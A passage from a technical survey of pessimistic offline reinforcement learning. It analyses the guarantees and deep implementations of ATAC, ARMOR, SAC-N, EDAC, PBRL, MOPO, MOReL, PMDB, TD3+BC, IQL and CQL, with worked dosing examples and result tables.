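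Theorem 5 compares π̄ with any policy π in Π. If realizability and completeness hold exactly, and λ grows in proportion to n^(2/3), then with high probability

$$J(\pi)-J(\bar\pi) \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \frac{V_{\max}\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/3} + \frac{1}{K(1-\gamma)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\langle d^\pi\setminus\nu,\; f_k-\mathcal{B}^{\pi_k}f_k\big\rangle.$$

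Here ε_opt is the actor's average regret, and the angle brackets mean the sum, over states and actions, of the product of the two functions. As in Xie and colleagues' theorem, ν can be any distribution that the data cover with a coefficient of at most C, but the coefficient must now hold for the Bellman errors of all K of the actor's policies. If the data cover π in this sense, the last term is zero.

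Ignoring constants and the actor's regret, the rates compare as follows:

| Algorithm | Rate | Loss with a million records | Records needed for a loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version space with a hard limit | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 10 thousand |
| ATAC | n^(−1/3) | 0.01 | 1 million |
| PSPI with a general function class | n^(−1/5) | 0.063 | 10 billion |

ATAC's error bound shrinks more slowly with more data than the version-space algorithm's, because ATAC penalizes Bellman error instead of limiting it. A hard limit could recover the n^(−1/2) rate but would be difficult to implement.

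ATAC has a better guarantee than PSPI because Theorem 5 assumes a policy class of fixed size, while PSPI's class grows with every round. With PSPI's class, ATAC would have the same guarantee as PSPI, so the improvement doesn't come from relative pessimism. The fixed class also makes the oracle harder to build. Cheng and colleagues know of a provably efficient one only for linear functions and softmax policies. Li, Zhang and Jiang showed with counterexamples in 2026 that, for some fixed policy classes, no update based only on averages over the data can drive the regret to zero. The 0.01 in the table is therefore for an algorithm that may not be possible to build.

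The guarantee against the behaviour policy is stronger. Proposition 6, the finite-data version of Proposition 3, gives

$$J(\pi_b)-J(\bar\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\lambda V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)\,n} + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}.$$

If there are a million records and values lie between 0 and 1, then, ignoring constants, a λ of up to 1,000 adds at most 0.001 to the loss. A λ of 10,000, roughly what Theorem 5 recommends, adds 0.01. A λ of a million adds 1, the full range of the values, so the bound guarantees nothing. The guarantee for "every λ" is therefore useful only when λ is much smaller than n.

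The bound does not require completeness because the critic's quality hardly matters here. In the proof, the loss against π contains the critic's average Bellman error on the data minus its average Bellman error over the states and actions π visits. When π is the behaviour policy, the two averages are equal and cancel, however large the errors are.

### The deep algorithm and its departures from the proof

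The deep version trains one policy network and two critic networks. After 100 epochs of plain imitation, it runs for 900 epochs of 2,000 steps each. Every step does the following:

1. Draw 256 transitions at random from the dataset.
2. Move each critic one gradient step towards a lower value of G + λ𝓔ʷ, where 𝓔ʷ is a substitute for the Bellman error, and scale its weights back if they have grown too large.
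3. Move the policy one much smaller step towards a higher G under the first critic, while keeping its actions random enough.
4. Move a slowly changing copy of each critic, called a target network, 0.5% of the way towards the current critic.

**Two learning rates approximate the exact critic.** In the proof, the critic finds the best response to each new policy before the actor updates again. In the deep version, the critic takes only one gradient step between actor updates, but its learning rate is 0.0005, a thousand times the actor's. If the policy barely changes while the critic adjusts, the critic should stay close to its best response. With neural networks this is a heuristic, since gradient steps may end far from the minimum. To choose the two rates without testing any policy in the simulator, Cheng and colleagues set λ to 0, tried several combinations on two datasets and kept the one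 that best imitated the recorded actions.

ATAC replaces the no-regret oracle with ADAM, a standard gradient method that adapts the step size for each parameter. ADAM has no guaranteed bound on regret for neural networks, but it has worked well in other algorithms whose theory requires a no-regret update. ATAC also sets a lower limit on the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness, to imitate the softmax policies in the theory.

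**The loss has no second regression.** The substitute for the Bellman error mixes two squared gaps:

$$\mathcal{E}^w(f,\pi) = (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi))^2\big] + w\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s,a)-r-\gamma \bar f(s',\pi))^2\big].$$

In the second gap, f̄ is the lower of the two target networks' values. This is ordinary bootstrapping, which can diverge because the targets move as the critics learn. In the first gap, the targets come from f itself, and the gradient passes through both sides. The objective then stays fixed, which makes training more stable, but without the correction it penalizes functions whose values vary between possible next states. Jiang and Xie point out that this bias remains even with infinite data. The corrected loss might not have worked either, because it is hard to tune with neural networks. The simulated robots in Cheng and colleagues' tests move deterministically,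 so the bias comes only from sampling the policy's next action. It would probably be larger on hospital records, where the same dose can have different effects.

**Weight limits replace a fixed function class.** The algorithm keeps the norm of each critic layer's weights at or below 100. Without such a limit, the critic could make G very negative at small λ by scaling up its outputs. Cheng and colleagues found that the limit was crucial for stable training across values of λ and that a softer penalty on large weights was less reliable. The limit bounds the complexity of the class but doesn't ensure that the class contains Q^π or is complete.

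**The last policy replaces the mixture.** The theorems are about the mixture π̄, while Cheng and colleagues report either the final policy or the best of nine saved during training. In an adversarial game, a single policy can perform very differently from the mixture. In the bacterial outbreak described earlier, an actor that always switched to the better-looking drug would alternate between L and R forever. The mixture of its policies would cure about half of the patients whichever bacterium was responsible, but the last policy could cure none.

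The actor uses only the first critic because taking the lower of the two critics' values made training oscillate when λ was small. ATAC's design draws on the theorems, but because of these choices, none of them applies to the trained networks.

### Experiments on the loss and on λ

Cheng and colleagues tested the mixed loss by varying w on three Hopper datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of offline data for simulated robots, with ten random seeds per setting. With w = 1, which is pure bootstrapping, the Bellman error diverged on the main test dataset and training was unstable on the others. With w = 0, training was stable but the policies were poor. Intermediate values were usually much better than either extreme, and the other experiments all use w = 0.5. ATAC's stability therefore depends heavily on a part of the algorithm that the theory doesn't cover, though the test involved only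 one robot.

"Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning" compares relative with absolute pessimism by replacing G in the critic's loss with the policy's value at the starting state and keeping the rest of the algorithm. This was the first deep implementation of PSPI. It was often competitive, but on a mixture of medium and expert Hopper data its median final score was 46.5, below the behaviour policy's 64.7, while ATAC scored 111.9, even with λ chosen separately for each algorithm. The result fits the theory, but it could also arise because G applies pressure to the critic in every recorded state, while the absolute version applies it only at the start, where it may have little effect on a partly bootstrapped critic.

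The sweep over λ covered 24 datasets, again with ten seeds per setting, and set λ to 0 and to powers of four from 1/256 to 256. On one Hopper dataset, ATAC stayed above the behaviour policy for λ between about 0.01 and 10, while the absolute version did so only within a narrow range. On all four Hopper datasets in the main comparison, ATAC fell below the behaviour policy only at very large λ, as Proposition 6 predicts. The curves show the best of nine saved policies from each run, and choosing that policy by testing in the simulator inflates the results of both algorithms.

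Cheng and colleagues also report results for every saved policy, across all values of λ, all seeds and all epochs after the first 100. Leaving aside the human and cloned datasets discussed below, the median policy was better than the behaviour policy on 11 of 16 datasets. The other five all contain expert data, which leaves little room for improvement. But some policies were much worse than the behaviour policy. On Hopper's medium-replay data, the median policy's return was more than six times the behaviour policy's, but at least 30% of policies had returns at least 90% below the behaviour policy's. On expert data for a simulated hand that hammers a nail, half of the policies had returns at least 60% below it. Some of these poor policies came from a λ that was too large or from unfinished training, so they don't contradict Proposition 6. But they mean that a user can't rely on any single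 trained network being at least as good as the behaviour policy.

Cheng and colleagues suggest tuning λ through deployment. A hospital would start with λ = 0, which approximately copies its doctors, and raise λ step by step until performance falls. This partly solves the tuning problem that PSPI leaves open, though it requires some interaction. In their experiments, the best λ was usually 64 for the simulated walking robots other than HalfCheetah, and smaller for datasets with expert data, where a learner that copies the expert has less need of the rewards.

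### Human demonstrations

ATAC didn't improve on the behaviour policy on any of the eight "human" and "cloned" datasets, whatever the value of λ. In these datasets, a simulated hand twirls a pen, hammers a nail, opens a door or moves a ball. The human datasets contain human demonstrations, and the cloned datasets add data from a policy trained to imitate them. On the human ball-moving data, for example, the behaviour policy scored 86.1 and ATAC's final policy scored 0.1. None of the other offline algorithms in the comparison improved on the behaviour policy either.

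Cheng and colleagues suspect that the behaviour policy π_b lies outside the policy class Π. ATAC's policy depends only on the current state and draws its action from a Gaussian. A person may act on what happened several seconds ago, or pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A Gaussian fitted to both routes is centred on the obstacle. If π_b isn't in Π, the actor can no longer guarantee an estimate of 0 by choosing π_b, and the last step of the proof of Proposition 3 fails.

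Plain imitation with the same kind of policy also scored far below the demonstrators, which supports this explanation. But too few demonstrations could also explain the low score, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test a richer policy class.

### ARMOR and later work

The behaviour policy is not always the policy that one wants to improve. For example, a hospital might want to improve its dosing protocol but only have records from before the protocol was introduced. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extends relative pessimism to any reference policy π_ref. Its algorithm, ARMOR, keeps a version space of whole decision processes whose fit to the data is within a set margin of the best. For each policy, ARMOR finds the process in this version space that gives the policy the smallest advantage over π_ref. It then picks the policy for which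 that smallest advantage is largest.

If the version space contains the true process and Π contains π_ref, the learned policy is at least as good as the reference, by the same argument as before, even if the data do not cover the reference. To compete with another policy, ARMOR needs data that cover both that policy and the reference.

In Bhardwaj and colleagues' example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells. The reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, but the data contain only moves to the left. The reference policy always goes right. Many offline methods would learn to go left. ARMOR goes right because some processes that fit the data have a large reward at the right end, and in those processes going left does worse than the reference policy. ARMOR would also go right if the right end had no reward, since the data would be identical.

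The choice of reference therefore partly determines the goal. In the earlier example, the old treatment cures 40% of patients and the new one cures either everyone or no one. Relative pessimism keeps whichever treatment is the reference. Maximizing the worst-case return selects the old treatment. Minimizing the worst-case regret, the loss compared with the better treatment, gives the new one to 60% of patients. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that no proof can show which of these goals is right. They use the distinction to explain why Xiao and colleagues found optimism and pessimism equally good for bandits. Those rules are optimistic or pessimistic about return, but Xiao and colleagues judge them by regret.

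The deep version of ARMOR trains a model of the environment together with the critics. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it on 14 datasets, including the human and cloned ones, using a reference policy that imitated expert data the learner didn't have. ARMOR was no worse than the reference on all 14 and clearly better on five, but they used a lenient test that counted it as no worse if the confidence intervals overlapped. The learned policy also added a correction to the reference's actions, so it could match the reference by keeping the correction near zero. With a reference that was in the policy class by construction, ARMOR made progress on the hammer, door and ball tasks, where it had made almost none without such a reference. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the adversary is too weak, meaning that training stops far from the worst model.

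*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its Q-network with the help of a second, more pessimistic policy. It uses the same pessimism weight in every test environment and gradually reduces the permitted distance between the two policies to zero during training.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains 100 policies offline and chooses among them during deployment. In a separate comparison on two robots and two kinds of dataset, the pessimistic policy did better when the online task matched the one in the data, while the optimistic policy did better on a new task, in all four settings. This suggests that when a user tunes ATAC through deployment, a λ chosen on one task may be too low for the next.

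## Caution through ensembles, learned models and imitation

ATAC and CQL lower the values of the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones, without estimating how wrong each value might be. PEVI's penalty estimates the error, but it needs features known in advance, and a deep network learns its features during training. Some deep methods therefore estimate the error from disagreement between several networks, or from a learned model of the environment. Others keep the policy close to the recorded actions without estimating the error.

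### The lowest of several Q-networks

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, start from soft actor-critic, which normally trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their values. Their version, SAC-N, trains N networks on one shared target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s',a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,s').$$

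The policy then maximizes the lowest of the N values. (Both steps also include soft actor-critic's usual bonus for randomness.) The penalty is the gap between the networks' average and their minimum. If the N values were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest would average m − c_N σ, where c_N depends only on N:

| Networks | c_N if errors are independent | Effective c_N if errors have correlation 0.9 |
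|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 0.96 |

If the networks' value estimates have a correlation of 0.9, 500 networks give a smaller penalty than four independent ones would. Some correlation is inevitable because the networks are trained on the same records, and in SAC-N also on the same target. If that target is too high, all the networks can overestimate the value by similar amounts, and the spread of their estimates won't reveal the error.

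SAC-N needed 500 networks on one Hopper dataset. An and colleagues trace this to the networks' gradients, which show how each network's value changes as the action changes. Suppose an action is a pair of drug doses, and all the networks agree on the value of a recorded pair a. At a distance k from a in direction w, the variance of their values is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q_j(s,a+kw)\big) \approx k^2\, w^\top \mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\, w.$$

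If all the networks' values rise equally steeply with the first drug's dose, their values will also match at higher doses that no patient received, and taking the minimum will not lower the estimate. An and colleagues prove that when the gradients have length 1 and every pair has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε, there is a direction in which the variance is at most k²ε divided by the number of action dimensions.

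Their second algorithm, ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC), adds the average similarity between the critics' gradients to their loss, weighted by η. On the Hopper tasks it needed fewer than 50 networks, whereas SAC-N needed 200 to 500. The proposition explains how an ensemble can miss an error, but it doesn't guarantee that EDAC's estimates are low or that its policy is good.

More data should make SAC-N's networks agree, which should shrink its penalty. It is less clear that EDAC's penalty would shrink, because its similarity term keeps the same weight relative to the average Bellman error however large the dataset is. The term therefore keeps pushing the gradients apart even where the data would determine them, so part of EDAC's penalty may reflect the choice of η rather than remaining error.

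### Penalizing disagreement on sampled actions

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give each network its own target, which removes one source of shared error. Their algorithm, PBRL, measures uncertainty as the standard deviation U(s, a) of the networks' values. For recorded actions, network k's target is

$$r + \gamma\big[Q_k(s',a') - \beta_{\text{in}}\, U(s',a')\big].$$

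Bai and colleagues found that this did too little to control the values of unrecorded actions. PBRL therefore also samples actions from the current policy in recorded states, and trains each network towards

$$\max\{0,\; Q_k(s,a) - \beta_{\text{out}}\, U(s,a)\}.$$

PBRL's theory covers linear decision processes, where the spread of the networks' estimates approximates PEVI's elliptical penalty. Theorem 1 shows that the elliptical penalty meets PEVI's condition if the sampled actions cover every direction in feature space and each has its true Bellman update as its target. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this update is unknowable for actions missing from the data, so PBRL uses its own estimate minus a penalty as the target.

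In a lookup table, each round of training with that substitute would lower all the networks' values for an unrecorded action by the same amount. Their disagreement would stay the same, so the values would keep falling until they reached zero instead of settling at a sensible value. In a neural network, fitting the recorded actions also keeps the values of similar unrecorded ones from falling as far, so the size of the drop depends on how the network generalizes. When Bai and colleagues used zero as the target instead, the values were too pessimistic and the policies were worse.

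PBRL's multipliers also differ from the theory. The theorem's multiplier is of order H√d, which is 1,000 for 100 steps and 100 features, while PBRL did best with β_in between 0.0001 and 0.01. Bai and colleagues start β_out high and lower it during training, so the penalty shrinks even without new data, though it can also shrink because more data make the networks agree.

### MOPO: from model error to a reward penalty

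Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, object that people rarely know enough about a value function to judge how a Q-network should generalize. People can more easily supply prior knowledge about the dynamics, for example that the dynamics are smooth, so similar doses have similar effects. A learner that models the dynamics can also estimate what happens in states missing from the dataset.

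Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derive a penalty from the error of such a model. Let T̂ be the learned next-state probabilities and Ĵ(π) the return that π would earn if they were correct, and suppose the rewards are known. Now imagine a patient whose first j transitions follow the model and whose later ones follow reality. With j = 0 the expected return is J(π), and as j grows it approaches Ĵ(π). Raising j by one replaces a single real transition with a modelled one, which changes the return by the difference in the value of the next state. Adding up these changes gives

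$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\big[G(s_t,a_t)\big], \qquad G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}[V^\pi(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}[V^\pi(s')].$$

The learner can't compute G because it doesn't know the true value V^π. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so G is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between T̂ and T. Let u(s, a) be any number at least as large as that distance. Then

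$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,u(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the return in the learned model with a penalty subtracted from every reward. MOPO maximizes this quantity, and Theorem 4.4 compares the result with any other policy π:

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\; J(\pi)-\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

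The factor of two arises for the same reason as PEVI's. If γ = 0.99 and u is 0.01 everywhere, the bound on the loss is 198, although no return can exceed 100. The bound falls to about 2 only when u is reduced to 0.0001.

For the deep version, Yu and colleagues train several networks that each predict a normal distribution over the next state and reward. They replace u with the largest standard deviation that any network predicts, and choose the multiplier by hand. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

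MOPO's penalty is a predicted spread, which includes real randomness, although descriptions of it often refer to disagreement between models. If a dose helps half of all patients at random, a perfect model trained on unlimited records would still predict a wide spread, and MOPO would penalize the dose even though the theoretical u would be zero. MOPO can also penalize too little, because networks can predict a narrow spread in places where they are all wrong.

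### MOReL: stopping where the model is unreliable

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use the model only where it is reliable. A state-action pair counts as known if the learner can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most u_max. Any unknown pair leads to an extra state, HALT, where the policy receives the lowest possible reward forever. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, and both the planning and the starting distribution are exact, then

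$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{4\gamma\,u_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T_U}\big],$$

where T_U is the time at which the optimal policy first reaches an unknown pair. With γ = 0.99, the second term is about 181 if this happens at step 10 and 1.3 if it happens at step 500. More data reduce the first term, but the second term stays if the behaviour policy never visits the region in question. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can avoid a loss of nearly this size from missing data.

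They also bound the loss against the behaviour policy by an error that shrinks like 1/√n. That bound depends on the smallest nonzero transition probability, so it doesn't apply directly to robots with continuous states. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that the original MOReL proof gives no such rate. That statement probably refers to the earlier conference version, since Kidambi and colleagues later extended the relevant lemma.

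The deep version of MOReL trains four models and halts when any two of them predict next states that are too far apart. This test measures disagreement between the models, and random outcomes alone don't trigger it because it compares their average predictions. The penalty for halting stays the same size as data accumulate, but the unknown region should shrink. However, the threshold is tuned, and if all four models make the same error on a state-action pair, MOReL will treat that pair as known.

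*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts MOPO's penalty and MOReL's halting rule into one framework, where researchers can combine them. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated episode when it reaches an uncertain state-action pair, which is equivalent to entering a HALT state with a reward of zero. This is pessimistic only if the total reward the policy misses would have been positive.

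### Pessimism-modulated dynamics belief

Guo and colleagues argue that both methods can penalize uncertainty that doesn't affect an action's value. Suppose the models leave it uncertain which of two conditions a dose will lead to, but both are equally valuable. MOPO may lower the reward for the dose and MOReL may halt, even though the dose's value is certain.

Their method, pessimism-modulated dynamics belief (PMDB), starts from a probability distribution over possible dynamics. For each state and action it draws N candidates, ranks them by the value they give to the next state, and uses the k-th lowest:

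$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N}\Big[\,k\text{-th lowest of } \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau_i,\,a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big].$$

Guo and colleagues use N = 10 and k = 2. Suppose a dose has a 90% chance of leading to a condition worth 10 and a 10% chance of leading to one worth 0, and each candidate predicts one or the other with certainty. The average is 9 and the worst case is 0. The second-lowest of ten draws is 0 about 26% of the time, so PMDB values the next condition at about 7.4. PMDB would subtract nothing if both conditions were worth 10.

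Repeating this update provably converges, and it is equivalent to using an ordinary decision process that gives more weight to pessimistic dynamics. With N = 10 and k = 2, the weight is greatest for dynamics about 11% of the way up the ranking. Raising N lowers every value, and raising k increases it. PMDB averages over the distribution when N = k = 1, and approaches a fixed percentile as N and k grow in proportion.

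None of these theorems bounds the loss for a given amount of data. If the distribution narrows to the true dynamics as data accumulate, the adjustment disappears. In the experiments, however, the distribution is an equal-weight mixture of trained networks, so errors the networks share are as much of a problem as in the other ensembles.

### Staying near the recorded actions

Policy constraints avoid the problem of estimating errors. TD3+BC, which *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced, adds one imitation term to the online algorithm TD3. TD3 trains two Q-networks, uses the lower of their values in its targets, and trains a policy π(s) that always gives the same action in the same state. With the extra term, the policy maximizes

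$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{Q(s,\pi(s))}{\bar Q} - b\,\|\pi(s)-a\|^2\right].$$

Here 𝒟 is the dataset, b sets the strength of the imitation, and Q̄ is the average absolute Q-value in the current batch. Dividing by Q̄ keeps the balance between the terms from depending on the reward scale and, according to *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), stabilizes training.

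The penalty depends only on distance, so like Buckman and colleagues' proximal penalties it doesn't shrink with more data. If the scaled value rises by 0.4 for each extra milligram of a drug and b is 0.1, the policy will choose a dose 2 mg above the recorded average, even if the best dose is 5 mg above it. The squared distance also pulls the policy towards the average of the recorded actions, which may be an action that nobody took, as in the earlier example of passing an obstacle on the left or the right.

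TD3+BC was published without a performance theorem. The closest result is Buckman and colleagues' bound for proximal penalties, but it uses total variation distance, whereas TD3+BC penalizes squared distance between actions. A policy that always gives one exact dose has a total variation distance of 1 from doctors whose doses vary continuously, however close that dose is to their average. A bound on value based on squared distance would require assuming that similar doses have similar values.

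Other constraints measure distance differently. Kumar and colleagues' BEAR is designed to keep the learned policy within the range of actions that the behaviour policy takes, so the learned policy can still choose good actions that are rare. BRAC, a family of algorithms from 2019, penalizes a divergence between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. One version applies the penalty to both the policy and the value estimates, and another applies it only to the policy. These penalties don't go to zero with more data either, if the two policies differ.

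*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls TD3+BC a de facto standard baseline and extends it to ReBRAC by adding later design choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline.

### IQL: learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never asks its Q-network about an unrecorded action. It looks for the better actions in the dataset with a statistic called an expectile. The τ-expectile of a random quantity x is the number m that minimizes

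$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbf{1}(x<m)|\,(x-m)^2\,\big],$$

where **1**(x < m) is 1 if x is below m and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5 this is the mean. With τ = 0.7, values above m have a weight of 0.7 and values below it have a weight of 0.3, so m moves up.

Suppose doctors gave four doses equally often in some condition, and their Q-values are 0, 2, 4 and 10. The mean is 4. For τ = 0.7, m lies between 4 and 10 and must balance the weighted distances on either side:

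$$0.3\,\big[(m-0)+(m-2)+(m-4)\big] = 0.7\,(10-m),$$

which gives m = 5.5. The 0.9-expectile is 8 and the 0.99-expectile is about 9.8.

IQL repeats three regressions:

1. Fit V(s) to the τ-expectile of Q(s, a) over the recorded actions.
2. Fit Q(s, a) to r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error.
3. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving each one a weight of exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

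The second regression averages over next states, so a lucky transition doesn't make an action look good if there are enough records of that action. In the third regression, with β = 0.5, the best of the four doses gets about 93% of the total weight.

As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q-value among the recorded actions, so with ideal regressions IQL can estimate the value of the best policy that uses only those actions. This result holds in the limit and gives no error bound for a finite dataset. Raising τ also makes V more sensitive to Q-values that are too high by chance.

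IQL doesn't subtract a penalty. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) builds a newer kind of policy on IQL's critic and gives 0.7 as the typical τ. It describes the expectile as a conservative estimate. The 0.7-expectile of 5.5 is conservative compared with the maximum of 10, but it is higher than the average of 4. The gap between 5.5 and 10 doesn't estimate error, and it would stay the same if every record were duplicated a thousand times.

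The number of records affects IQL through imitation. In the earlier example, treatment A had 10,000 patients and a 50% recovery rate, while treatment B had one patient, who recovered. If the Q-network fits these averages exactly, IQL values B at 1 and A at 0.5. With β = 3, the policy still gives B to only about 0.04% of patients, because B has one record to imitate. With β = 20, it gives B to 69%. PEVI would reject B because its value is uncertain, but IQL avoids B only if β is small enough that B's rarity outweighs its higher estimated value.

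As an alternative to IQL's third regression, *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) gives a way to get a policy from the critic with a loss like TD3+BC's, which maximizes Q at the policy's own action and adds an imitation term. The critic still learns only from recorded actions, but the policy can then exploit the critic's errors on unrecorded ones, and only the imitation term limits this.

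## Measurements of how well the penalties track real error

Suppose doctors give a drug to 10% of the patients in a given condition. In 100 records of that condition, 10 patients received the drug, so a count penalty of 1/√N, where N is the number of patients who received it, is 0.32. In 10,000 records, 1,000 patients received it and the penalty is 0.03. The error in the drug's estimated average reward shrinks at the same rate, so the penalty stays proportional to the error.

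The penalty in CQL doesn't behave this way. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the Q-function to minimize

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal B}^{\pi}\hat Q_k(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

averaged over the recorded states. The second part is the usual regression towards the targets from the previous round. The first part lowers the values of actions drawn from a distribution ν, which is close to the learned policy, and raises the values of the recorded actions. If every state and action has its own table entry, setting the derivative to zero gives

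$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\Big(\frac{\nu(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}-1\Big).$$

If ν always chooses the drug, the penalty is α(1/0.1 − 1) = 9α. The formula doesn't include the number of records, so with α at about 0.035, the penalty is 0.32 at both 100 and 10,000 records. That equals the count penalty at 100 records and is ten times the count penalty at 10,000.

If ν is the learned policy π, the CQL penalty, averaged over the policy's own actions, is α times the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the behaviour policy. This divergence is the sum of π(a|s)²/π_b(a|s) over all actions, minus 1, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. It is a proximal penalty in Buckman and colleagues' sense because it measures how far the policy has moved from the recorded behaviour.

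### What the theory requires of α, and how people set it

Theorem 3.2 in the CQL paper says that the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value in every recorded state if

$$\alpha>\frac{C R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}-1\Big)\Big]^{-1}.$$

N(s) is the number of records of state s, R_max is the largest reward, and C depends on the noise and the permitted probability of failure. With a hundred times the data in every state, α can be ten times smaller. Because the maximum is taken over states, a single α has to be large enough for the state that requires the largest value, which makes it too large for the others.

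The formula also requires a large α for policies close to the behaviour policy. If there is only one other drug, a policy that gives the first drug to 20% of patients, instead of the behaviour policy's 10%, has a divergence of 0.11, while a policy that gives it to everyone has a divergence of 9. The 20% policy therefore needs an α 81 times as large, because its penalty is close to zero but its sampling error isn't.

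For the simulated robots, Kumar and colleagues tried a fixed α of 5 and a rule that adjusts α automatically, and the rule worked better. The rule compares a threshold τ with the gap between a soft maximum of the Q-values in a state and the average Q-value of the recorded actions. α rises when the gap exceeds τ and falls towards zero when the gap is smaller. They used τ = 10 for the walking robots.

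This rule uses neither the amount of data nor an estimate of the error. If the best action is truly worth 15 more than the recorded average, the rule pushes the estimated gap down to 10, even with unlimited data. If the estimated gap never reaches 10, the rule removes the penalty, even with only twenty records.

On Atari games, Kumar and colleagues set α by hand, to 4 when they used 1% of the data and to 1 when they used 10%. Under the theorem's square-root rule, ten times as much data would reduce α by a factor of 3.2, which is close to the factor of 4 they used.

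They also describe a variant that gives the Bellman error more weight as the dataset grows. For a fixed α, its penalty, α(ν − π_b)/N(s, a), shrinks like 1/N, while the error shrinks only like 1/√N. An α that just covers the drug's error at 100 records gives a penalty of 0.003 at 10,000 records, a tenth of the error. This variant remains a lower bound only if α grows with the data.

### Predicted and actual policy values

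Kumar and colleagues checked whether CQL's estimates really are low when the automatic rule sets α. They averaged the value that each algorithm predicted for its own policy over the recorded states and subtracted the policy's actual discounted return. The comparison included a pointwise version of CQL, which lowers the values of the policy's actions without raising the recorded ones, and ensembles that use the lowest of several networks' values. All three datasets are from Hopper:

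| Dataset | CQL | Pointwise CQL | 2 networks | 4 networks | 10 networks | 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 2.9 million | 320,000 | 24,000 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 60,000 | 8,900 | 2,500 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 440 million | 1.1 trillion | 885,000 |

Hopper's discounted returns are a few hundred at most, so the ensembles' values had diverged. Adding networks usually helped, but twenty were far too few. An and colleagues likewise found that SAC-N needs 200 to 500 networks on Hopper. BEAR, which constrains the policy, overestimated by 4 on the medium data and by about 1,400 on the mixed data.

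CQL's gaps were negative on all three datasets, as the theory predicts, and closer to zero than those of its pointwise version. But a negative average gap doesn't show that the Q-function ranks actions correctly. Suppose doctors give drug A to 90% of patients and drug B to 10%, and ν gives each drug half the time. The formula then raises A's value by 0.44α and lowers B's by 4α, so the average under ν falls by 1.8α whichever drug is better. If B is better by less than 4.4α, CQL ranks A first, and more data won't correct the mistake while ν stays the same.

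The average also doesn't show that A's value is now too high. Theorem 3.2 allows this overestimate because it only bounds the average over the policy's actions.

### How a shared target can turn a penalty into a bonus

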